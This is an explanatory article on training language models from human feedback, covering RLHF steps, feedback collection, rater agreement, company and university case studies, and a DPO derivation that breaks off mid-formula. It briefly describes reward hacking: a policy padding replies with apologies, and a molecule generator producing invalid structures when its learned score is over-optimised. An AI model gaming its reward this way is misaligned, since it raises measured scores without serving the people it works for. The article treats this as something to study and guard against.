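# Task-Specific Training from Human Feedback in Companies and Universities, Compared with Tuning for General Benchmarks

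## How human feedback trains a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a given text. It generates text by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. Most of its command of language and facts comes from training to predict very large amounts of text, which includes good answers, bad answers and a lot of material that doesn't answer any question. Training on human feedback comes afterwards. People judge the model's outputs, and the training makes outputs like the ones they preferred more probable.

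Organisations use the technique for different purposes. A travel company's support team wants good replies to its own customers, so it might collect its agents' judgments of draft replies and train a model on them. This is task-specific training, which is further training on human judgments about one task, or a small family of tasks, that the organisation cares about. A developer that sells one model to everybody has a harder time knowing what a good result is. It relies heavily on benchmarks, which are public sets of questions or problems with a fixed scoring method, because anyone can use them to compare models. When scores on general public tests guide the choice of data, methods and model versions, the developer is doing benchmark-oriented tuning. The support team and the developer may well use the same algorithms, but they differ in who or what decides that an output is good. The developer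 also faces the problem that public test questions tend to appear in later training data.

### Before any feedback

Pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage, trains a model only to predict the next token across a huge corpus. The RLHF Book, a 2026 textbook by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on several open models, compares the output of a pre-trained model with that of a model trained further. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has only been pre-trained, named George W. Bush. It then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later training stages, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

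Those later stages are called post-training, which covers everything after pre-training that shapes how the model behaves. Lambert (2026) said in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a November talk at Cornell University, that the term began at OpenAI and first became prominent in public with the release of GPT-4 in 2023.

### A customer's message in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of post-training, and its classic recipe has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that most later work starts from. The team, at OpenAI, used it to produce a family of models named InstructGPT.

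Suppose one of the travel company's customers writes: "My host cancelled the night before I arrive. What happens to my money?" A base model could easily continue with a complaint from another traveller, because one complaint often follows another on a web forum.

Training starts with demonstrations. An experienced agent writes the reply the customer should get, which says that the refund is automatic and takes up to ten days, and explains how to find another room tonight. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to make this reply more probable after the customer's message. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the text now comes from chosen examples instead of the open web. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, with demonstrations from a team of about 40 contractors.

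*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already pointed out that the imitation objective does not distinguish between errors that matter and errors that don't. In the refund reply, training may penalize the model no more for writing "five days" where the agent wrote "ten days" than for writing "sorry" where the agent wrote "apologies". The model also learns to imitate the poor demonstrations.

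In the next step, people compare the model's outputs. The fine-tuned model writes several replies to the cancelled guest. One gets the refund period right but is a little stiff. Another is warm but wrongly tells the guest to take it up with the host. The agent picks the stiff one. A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same input and a record of which one a person preferred. Comparing replies is much easier than writing demonstrations, and the judge doesn't have to be able to write an excellent answer, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

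Developers use the pairs to train a second network, the reward model. It is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number instead of a probability for each token. Training pushes the score of the preferred reply above the score of the other, and the gap between two scores comes to represent the odds that a person would choose one over the other. At OpenAI, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. About 70% of the time, the resulting reward models correctly predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings were not used in training. The contractors agreed with each other only slightly more often, about 73% of the time.

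The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, receives the customer's message again, along with thousands of others for which nobody has written or ranked replies. It writes a reply to each message, and the reward model gives each whole reply a single score. An algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make the choices behind high-scoring replies more probable and those behind low-scoring replies less probable, and the cycle repeats. If the reward model has learned what the agent valued in the stiff reply, the policy gradually gives correct refund periods more often, in replies about cancelled flights as well as cancelled rooms.

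The policy can also drift toward worse replies, because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what people compared. If the agents who compared replies slightly preferred apologies, a policy optimized strongly enough might open every reply with three of them. Raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the fine-tuned model it started as. The penalty slows the drift but doesn't fix the reward model, which is one reason to collect comparisons on the new policy's replies and train the reward model again.

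The method worked well for OpenAI. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, or weights, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these preferences came from a small group of mostly English-speaking contractors, who followed instructions the researchers had written. Relying on such a group is a drawback in a model for the general public, but a support team might see it as an advantage, because it wants the model to reproduce the judgment of its own agents.

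### Strict and loose senses of RLHF

In the strict sense, RLHF has three steps: people compare outputs, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning optimises the policy against that reward model. Many people use the term much more broadly. Kaufmann and colleagues apply it to any approach in which human feedback defines the objective of reinforcement learning. Their list of feedback types includes numerical ratings, corrections, written comments and implicit feedback, meaning signals that people give without intending to teach. They add that the field has not agreed on these definitions. In everyday speech, the term also covers methods that train on preference pairs with no separate reward model.

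Most of the company projects in the following sections are RLHF only in the loose sense, because they train on labels or users' actions, or leave out one of the classic steps. Airbnb's project comes fairly close to the classic recipe. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 40 of the company's support agents choose between paired replies while serving real customers, but then trained the reply-writing model directly on those pairs, without reinforcement learning. The hedge fund Bridgewater did use reinforcement learning in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026), but its data were labels on financial documents, and its investment experts settled the contested ones.

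Other companies do not use annotators. Cursor, which makes a code editor, rewards a model when a programmer accepts its suggestion and penalises it when the programmer does not, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, based its reinforcement learning on whether customers' problems were actually resolved, VentureBeat reported.

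In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service model for Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. They trained it on its own failures, which were reviewed mostly by an outside AI model. A person approved each release, but it is debatable whether this counts as human feedback.

Where errors enter the training matters more than what the method is called. In strict RLHF, the weak point is the reward model, which may have learned the wrong thing from sound comparisons. A project that rewards accepted suggestions has no such model, but acceptance may not be a good sign of quality. Success or failure with one kind of signal is therefore only indirect evidence about another.

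### From single tasks to a general assistant

Learning from human preferences predates today's language models. Kaufmann and colleagues trace its modern form to work in 2011 on inferring an objective from people's choices between behaviours. Most later papers cite a 2017 study by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared clips of agents playing Atari games. The method's first uses in language models were task-specific. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used it for prose style and summaries in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and Stiennon and colleagues used it for summaries of Reddit posts.

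InstructGPT widened the range of inputs that a single model had to handle. Its training prompts came largely from people trying out OpenAI's models. Nearly half were requests to generate text, and the rest included open questions, brainstorming, chat and rewriting. In a footnote, Ouyang and colleagues remark that companies already routinely fine-tuned models on human data, each to get good performance on its own use case. InstructGPT was new because it was a general assistant. ChatGPT, released later in 2022, used the same methods with small differences in how OpenAI collected the data.

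InstructGPT shows that training for general use differs from training for benchmarks. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large compilations of public language-processing tasks, and compared all the models with a common baseline on prompts from its customers. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the baseline 73% of the time, compared with 30% for the model trained on FLAN and 27% for the one trained on T0. The researchers attributed the gap to public datasets favouring tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. These made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

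The comparison somewhat favored InstructGPT, since the test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts, though from different customers. But this advantage is roughly the argument for task-specific training, since a model does better on inputs like the ones people judged during its training. The result does not show that today's general models, which have had far broader post-training, would lose by a similar margin.

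General post-training has since become much more elaborate. Lambert describes developers adding stages through 2024, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and then large-scale reinforcement learning becoming central with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. By 2026, task-specific training had returned as an intermediate stage at some general-purpose laboratories, which trained many specialist models, one per domain, and merged what those had learned into a single general model.

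Post-training has also come to use far more computation relative to pre-training. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3. For the last quarter of 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Lambert, estimates that post-training and reinforcement learning account for 55% of the combined computing of Anthropic and OpenAI, and pre-training for 7%. Post-training appeals to developers who focus on benchmarks because it can raise scores substantially. When the Allen Institute for AI reworked the post-training of OLMoE, a small open model, and left most of the pre-training unchanged, the model's average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48, according to the RLHF Book.

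### Open weights and LoRA

No support team will spend on that scale, and none has to, because it can start from a model that a large developer has already built. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run the model and train it further. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and customers can train it only as far as the developer's service allows. Bridgewater started from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues repeated their Airbnb experiment on open-weight models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters.

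Training all the weights of such a model still takes a lot of hardware, often ten times as many chips as running it. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, needs much less. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains only two much thinner tables, which combine to form a small correction to the model's large tables of weights. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports that on GPT-3 it trains 10,000 times fewer parameters than full training and uses a third of the memory. The finished correction, called an adapter, is small enough that one server can hold many alongside a single base model, so the support team and the legal department, for example, could each have their own.

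Experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* suggest that LoRA loses little quality in most post-training, provided the settings are right. (The company runs Tinker, the training service that Bridgewater used, so it has an interest in the result.) LoRA matched full training on small and medium-sized sets of demonstrations, and in reinforcement learning it did so even at rank 1, the smallest adapter size. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning gives the model little information to store. A demonstration teaches something with every token, while a score for a whole answer carries perhaps one bit. Ten thousand maths problems with 32 attempts at each therefore provide about 320,000 bits, while the smallest adapter for a model of 8 billion parameters has about 3 million parameters.

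Those reinforcement learning tests used maths problems with checkable answers, which give a clean reward. Human scores are noisier, but there is no obvious reason why noise would require a bigger adapter. LoRA did fall behind when the training data exceeded the adapter's capacity, but few support teams are likely to have that much data. The Airbnb pilot, for example, produced annotations from just over 5,000 cases.

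## Collecting human judgments for one task

A support team with only a few thousand judgments has to think about what each one records. Its agents can judge a draft reply in several ways, which take different amounts of time and each leave something out.

### Forms of feedback

In a pairwise choice, an agent picks the better of two draft replies, which produces a preference pair. Some projects also ask how much better the winner is, though developers often reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. The choice is quick once the agent has read both replies. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each choice costs about $1.30 with a crowdworker, and an expert's time costs more. The preference pair doesn't show whether either reply was fit to send. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) that the winner is often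 not correct, only better than the alternative.

An agent rates one reply at a time, with a score from one to five or a thumbs up or down. Each rating takes seconds, and ratings can show that both drafts were bad. But one agent may give a reply a 4 when another would give it a 2, and the same agent may become stricter after reading a few excellent replies.

If the task has a right answer, an expert can supply the correct label. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, had one physician label patients' messages as urgent or not, and as matters for a doctor or a medical assistant. A label can also be used to make a preference pair, in which the right answer is preferred to a wrong one. Labelling can be slow. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026) allows a few hours for a person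 to mark names and other entities in 75 to 100 texts. A label alone doesn't record the expert's reasons or doubts.

Collecting edits takes almost no extra work when experts have to correct drafts anyway. At the University of California, Irvine, clinicians correct notes that a commercial tool drafts from recordings of appointments, which leaves a version of each note from before and after the corrections. Comparing the two doesn't show why a clinician made a change. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 of the clinicians for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Some were correcting misheard drug names, while others were adding detail for billing or writing "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection. A model trained on such edits might learn to hedge everywhere. Clinicians also added facts that the tool had missed or had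 no access to, and training on those could teach a model to make facts up. Many other changes only affect layout. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes doctors turning paragraphs into lists as well as correcting doses, and both kinds of change count equally in a raw log of edits. Accept and reject signals like Cursor's take even less effort to collect, but they provide even less information about the reason.

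Rubric scores are the most demanding form of judgment. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI answers about mental health on eight five-point scales. Each psychiatrist gave 2,880 scores, after a 90-minute session to practise with the scales. Such scores can be less detailed than they appear. The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and likelihood of possible harm were so closely correlated (0.91) that the two scales were in effect measuring one thing.

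### Questions, prompts and outputs

Asking agents "Which reply is better?" works poorly if they haven't agreed on whether a friendly reply with the wrong refund period is better than a cold one with the right period. Written instructions should settle such conflicts in advance and include worked examples of difficult cases.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a project that built reward models from public preference data, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much the annotation set-up affects the resulting model. The same annotators checked three similar samples of preference pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model on each result. Before the annotators' checks, the model's average benchmark score was 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points. Guidelines written for each example raised the gain to 1.1 points. The gain was 3.2 points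 when annotators also followed a full protocol that included checking facts with a search engine and testing code. The samples themselves differed by up to 0.6 points, which could account for the 0.4-point gain but not the 3.2-point gain.

Even careful raters tend to favour long answers, neat formatting and a strong opening, and Lambert warns that the model learns these preferences. Showing the replies in random order prevents a habit of picking the left-hand one from skewing the results. A "neither is good enough" option keeps forced guesses out of the data.

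The customer messages should come from real use, including the awkward ones. In Savage and colleagues' study, a physician reviewed 2,400 messages from Stanford clinics, but the researchers excluded those that were ambiguous or needed no reply, leaving 1,800. The remaining labels are probably cleaner, but a working clinic would still receive messages like the excluded quarter.

The draft replies should come from the model in training or a close relative. Lambert calls such data on-policy, though in reinforcement learning the term refers more strictly to outputs of the very latest version. Models make different mistakes, so agents who compare another model's drafts may spend their time correcting ones that their own model never makes. Comparisons therefore become less useful as the model changes. Lambert describes a typical vendor contract as six weeks of weekly batches and puts the price of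 a small one at about $500,000. A team that isn't ready to train on each batch can waste much of the money. Human demonstrations for SFT stay useful longer, because they don't depend on what the model currently writes.

A cheaper way to build pairs of winning and losing answers is to take only the losing ones from the model about to be trained. *Enhancing biomarker based oncology trial matching using large language models* used this method, and its winning answers came from human annotators or from GPT-4 with human checks.

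### Measuring agreement

Before collecting thousands of judgments, a team can give the same hundred items to two people. Suppose that two agents independently mark 100 draft replies as fit or unfit to send:

| | Agent B: fit | Agent B: unfit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: fit | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Agent A: unfit | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 80 replies, but some of that is luck. Each agent passes 60% of the replies. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "fit" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and "unfit" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so they would agree on 52%. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with this chance agreement, $p_e$:

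$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.58$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, if nearly every item gets the same verdict. Suppose both agents pass 90 replies, and each rejects five of the other ten, but never the same ones. They agree 90% of the time, yet kappa is about −0.05. That is fair in one way, since they never agreed on a bad reply, but it rests on ten cases, so it makes sense to report both agreement and kappa. Other statistics, such as Gwet's AC1, depend less on how lopsided the verdicts are. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians who judged the same 50 items had a kappa of 0.47 and an AC1 of 0.50. Because these figures are so close, most of the disagreement was probably real.

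Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters, correcting for chance. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. A rater may also judge the same item differently the second time, so it helps to repeat a few items.

### The Novartis chemists

Medicinal chemists decide which compounds a drug project should make and test next, and they rely partly on instinct. In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) had 19 chemists choose promising molecular fragments from a set of about 4,000. Based on statistical models of their choices, most chemists seemed to use only one or two properties to decide, though they believed they used more. The chemists agreed little with one another, and mostly about which fragments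 to reject.

At the drug company Novartis, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, tried to train a model on chemists' intuition. They asked 35 chemists to imagine an early search for drug candidates and say which of two compounds they would follow up. They kept the question vague so that the chemists would answer quickly and by instinct. They asked for comparisons instead of ratings because earlier rating studies had found weak agreement, which they blamed partly on anchoring, the tendency to judge each item against an arbitrary starting point.

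The researchers first ran two trial rounds, with 9 and then 14 chemists. In each round, every chemist saw the same 200 distinct pairs, and there were 20 repeats. Fleiss' kappa between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. The chemists were more consistent with their own earlier choices, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.60 and 0.59. After the first round, they complained of "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both compounds had known toxic parts. The researchers filtered these out, but agreement didn't improve, though the second round also involved more chemists.

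Choung and colleagues then collected over 5,000 more choices over several months. Each pair now went to just one chemist, and the researchers treated the group as a single judge. A small neural network learned from these choices to score molecules, as a reward model scores replies. After every 1,000 choices, the researchers picked new pairs from those for which the network's predictions were least certain.

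They measured the model's predictions by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. On held-out pairs from the main study, AUROC rose from 0.60 with 1,000 training pairs to more than 0.74 with 5,000, and was still rising. On the pairs from the trial rounds, which the researchers never used for training, it rose over the first three batches and then stayed at around 0.75. Choung and colleagues suggest that the trial set was too small to show further gains. A perfect score was impossible because the chemists sometimes contradicted themselves.

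The learned score correlated only weakly (generally below 0.4) with the properties that chemistry software already computes, so it captured something new. But when a molecule-generating program optimised the score too far, it began to produce odd and even invalid structures, a clear case of reward hacking.

Choung and colleagues give the vagueness of the question as the main limitation. In a real project, chemists would also have data on a compound's activity and its behaviour in the body. People also tend to reduce a complicated choice to a few properties, which probably differ from one chemist to another. Some psychologists doubt that consistency is the right standard for good judgment. New compounds given to the model need the same filtering as its training data. The study did not follow compounds through development, so it shows that a model can learn chemists' preferences, but not that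 those preferences lead to better drugs. Novartis uses the score to shorten long lists of candidates. The data are public and have been reused in the benchmark ChemBench.

### How much data a narrow task needs

The chemists' results suggest that 5,000 comparisons may not have been enough. Savage and colleagues needed far fewer examples for some medical tasks, but Banerjee and colleagues needed thousands just to recover their starting performance.

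| Task | Training examples | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting urinary tract infections in patient descriptions | 300 | F1 from 0.63 to 0.98 | Savage and colleagues |
| Deciding whether a doctor or an assistant should answer a message | 1,300 | F1 from 0.55 to 0.74 | Savage and colleagues |
| Answering medical exam questions without multiple-choice options | 4,095 | Accuracy from 7% to 36% | Savage and colleagues |
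| Choosing between two molecules | About 5,000 pairs | AUROC above 0.74 | Choung and colleagues |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 12,000 pairs | Win rate from 41% to 53% | Banerjee and colleagues |

(F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The medical results are for Llama 3 8B, and the summarising results are for Qwen 2.5 7B.)

The infection task has an explicit rule, which a model can learn from a few hundred examples. Exam questions require medical knowledge, and 4,000 answers can supply only some of it. The type of task matters even when the method stays the same. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) trained simple classifiers for African languages. They needed 400 to 800 labels per language to reach 90–95% of their best achievable performance at sorting news by topic, but the paper advises planning for thousands to judge the sentiment of social media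 posts. The starting model matters too. A large pre-trained model had reached a similar level on news with ten examples per topic.

Training on a small dataset can also make a model worse. In Banerjee and colleagues' summarising test, Qwen's win rate against reference summaries fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human comparisons, and it took about 6,000 comparisons to recover. The researchers suggest that a little training damaged the model's existing ability to summarise, and that improving it required more data. Two other models, which could hardly summarise before training, showed no such drop.

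So a figure from another project is a rough guide at best. A team can instead test after each batch, as Choung and colleagues did, and stop when the results level off.

### Stretching expert time

One way to save expert time is to collect human labels only for the examples that will improve the model most. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a method from Microsoft, first used GPT-4o to label every preference pair. It then trained a reward model on these labels, found pairs where the reward model's preference differed from the label or where it scored the two answers almost equally, and sent a selection of those to people. After several rounds, people had labelled only 6% of one dataset, but accuracy at predicting human preferences had risen from 74.7% to 89.6%. A model trained on the resulting labels beat its starting version in 58% of comparisons, against 56% for one trained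 on fully human labels. Because the datasets are large, 6% can still mean thousands of judgments.

Other results conflict. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) selected pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and matched or beat other methods with as little as one-sixth of the data. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no advantage over random selection, and choosing the pairs made each training cycle about 20 times as long. The most likely explanation is that *ActiveUltraFeedback* chose among the outputs of 30 models of very different quality, while *Random Is Hard to Beat* chose among several answers from the one model being trained, all of which were useful for training it. A support team with one model is closer to the second case. Both studies used AI judges in place of people, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested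 only one selection method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

Results also depend on whom a team asks and how. In *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025), simple rules for assigning questions to experts produced win rates of 8–12%, compared with 22% when experts answered everything. Choosing questions and experts jointly came closer to 22%. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) recommends saving experts for the difficult cases and asking them for feedback in a form that AI annotators can use on the rest.

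Another way to save time is to let AI do most of the judging. In Liu and colleagues' project, annotators labelled a carefully checked core set of pairs, and AI models used those labels as examples when judging further pairs. The AI models and a reward model then filtered tens of millions more without human help. In a controlled test, however, filtering by AI alone improved the reward model by just 0.1 points, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. Giving the AI judges similar examples labelled by humans added another 0.9 points.

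Banerjee and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They put the cost of an AI-generated comparison at one or two cents and a human one at $1.30. At equal cost, human data never gave better results than AI data. On helpfulness, human data did better for two of three models, but only with a budget of $13,000, and on summaries it never matched the AI data. Splitting the budget between the two kinds of data didn't help.

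The results may conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues' annotators had detailed guidelines and search tools, whereas Banerjee and colleagues used existing human datasets, one of which was notably poor. Banerjee and colleagues also used an AI judge to score the final answers. This might have biased the scores towards data from other AI judges, although the judge agreed with two human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. Neither team studied a task whose standards are unwritten and known only to an organisation's experts. Cheap AI labels are probably good enough for judging whether a reply is clear, but less so for judging whether it follows an unwritten refund policy.

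A team that uses an AI judge should check it against its own experts, and overall agreement isn't a sufficient check. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), an AI judge matched clinicians' majority preference 70% of the time, but the bar was low, since individual clinicians matched their colleagues only 66% of the time. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, all four AI judges approved 14 to 32 percentage points more of the answers than the stricter of two independent clinicians did.

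### When experts disagree

Treating disagreement as noise and averaging it away works if raters share a standard and make random mistakes. Choung and colleagues roughly relied on this when they treated 35 chemists as one judge. *REALM* (2026) refines the idea with a training method that estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight to the more reliable ones, instead of taking a majority vote.

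Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging is a mistake when experts hold different standards. Their three psychiatrists had ICCs of 0.09 to 0.30 on the eight scales, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor agreement. They disagreed more over suicide and self-harm than over attention disorders. Agreement was lowest on whether an answer made the AI's limits clear. When one psychiatrist rated an answer 4 out of 5 on this scale, another rated it 2 in 96% of cases. Interviews showed that this was because the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. An average of 3 represents neither view, and weighting raters by reliability might not help either, since it could discount a principled minority as if they were careless.

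Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such divisions are. Averaging their scores improved reliability somewhat, giving an ICC between 0.22 and 0.56. Disagreement also depends heavily on the task. The physicians who graded exam answers for Savage and colleagues had an answer key and agreed 97% of the time.

Averaging judgments is reasonable for slips and borderline cases, but a consistent split usually means the organisation has a decision to make. If half the agents always offer a voucher and half never do, a manager should set the policy before anyone trains a model on it. Teams can leave room for either approach by recording who gave each judgment and sending disputed cases to senior experts, as Bridgewater did.

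### Consent, confidentiality and ownership

The Novartis chemists opted in and gave informed consent, and the company released their answers without names. The compounds came from a public database, so the release gave away no trade secrets. Consent and confidentiality are harder to secure in most workplaces. An agent who compares replies is also recording their own performance, and may reasonably ask whether a manager will see it. Students have a similar problem when a lecturer who grades them asks them to rate a tutoring model. Both agents and students need to be truly free to refuse.

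Patients' data need more protection. Savage and colleagues had approval from Stanford's ethics board, removed identifying details from the messages and trained on a secure cloud account. They published their other models but kept the ones trained on patients' messages private, which is sensible because a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. Confidentiality also limits who can judge the outputs. Xu and colleagues note that a company offering fine-tuning services may not be allowed to see all of a client's data, so the client's own experts have to do the judging.

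What a company can collect from customers depends largely on the contract. Doyle's *AI model training and fine-tuning* explains that Intercom trains on conversations with its AI agent after removing identifying details, but not on conversations with human agents. Intercom automatically excludes some clients, including those with US health-data agreements, data hosted in the EU or Australia, or negotiated contracts that predate September 2025, when new wording on data rights took effect. Other clients can opt out, though the customers who type the messages cannot, and Intercom then creates no further training data from those clients' conversations.

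Lambert warns that standard contracts from vendors of human feedback often forbid the buyer from openly releasing what it makes with the data. A university that plans to publish its model should check the contract before the first batch arrives.

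## Training on preference comparisons

After collecting a few thousand choices between draft replies, the travel company has to use them to update a model's weights. The classic method trains a reward model on the pairs and then runs reinforcement learning against its scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both steps and trains the policy directly on the pairs. Both methods make the same assumption about how choices relate to quality, and DPO's formula follows from the equations of the classic method.

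### From choices to scores

Both methods assume that every reply $y$ to a message $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that a person's choice between two replies depends on the gap between their scores. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

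The left side is the probability that a person prefers the first reply. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

The predicted preference depends only on the gap between two replies' scores. Adding ten points to every reply to the same message changes no prediction, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point by setting the average score of human-written summaries to 0. The formula also gives the same result whether people are indifferent or evenly split. If half the agents always prefer the reply with a voucher and half never do, the best-fitting gap is zero, as it would be if no agent cared about vouchers.

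To train the reward model, developers minimise this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the reply the person chose (the winner) and $y_l$ the one they rejected (the loser). The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the winner one point above the loser, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the winner is one point below. Large mistakes therefore produce a large loss, while widening a gap that is already correct reduces the loss by less and less. The formula extends easily to more than two options. Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four texts, because once a person has read the prompt, judging more options takes little extra reading.

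Reward models improve slowly with more data and larger networks. When Stiennon and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons, their reward model's accuracy on held-out choices rose by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the network added about 1.8. The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary with edits that made it shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, whereas human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

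### The reinforcement learning objective

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy $\pi$ that does best on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the replies the policy writes. Maximizing it alone would encourage reward hacking. The second term is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. In practice, the training program subtracts $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from each reply's score. If the policy is 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write a reply, the logarithm is 2, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the reply loses 0.2 points.

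The penalty limits reward hacking and stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring replies. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only style. A support team whose agents judged only tone would likewise depend on the penalty to keep its replies to refund requests on topic.

The standard algorithm for the early projects was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy in small steps. Many newer projects use GRPO, which compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. PPO takes a lot of computing power. Stiennon and colleagues needed a policy, a reward model and a third network that predicts the expected reward, all of the same size, as well as the frozen reference model. Reinforcement learning on their model with 6.7 billion parameters took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU is the type of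 chip used for such training).

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that this objective has a known best solution. For any scores $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows with the score. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible replies, makes the probabilities add up to 1. No policy does better, because the objective for a single message equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

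The solution is useless as it stands, because nobody can add up a sum over every possible reply. But taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two replies to the same message. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown best policy, gives the DPO loss:

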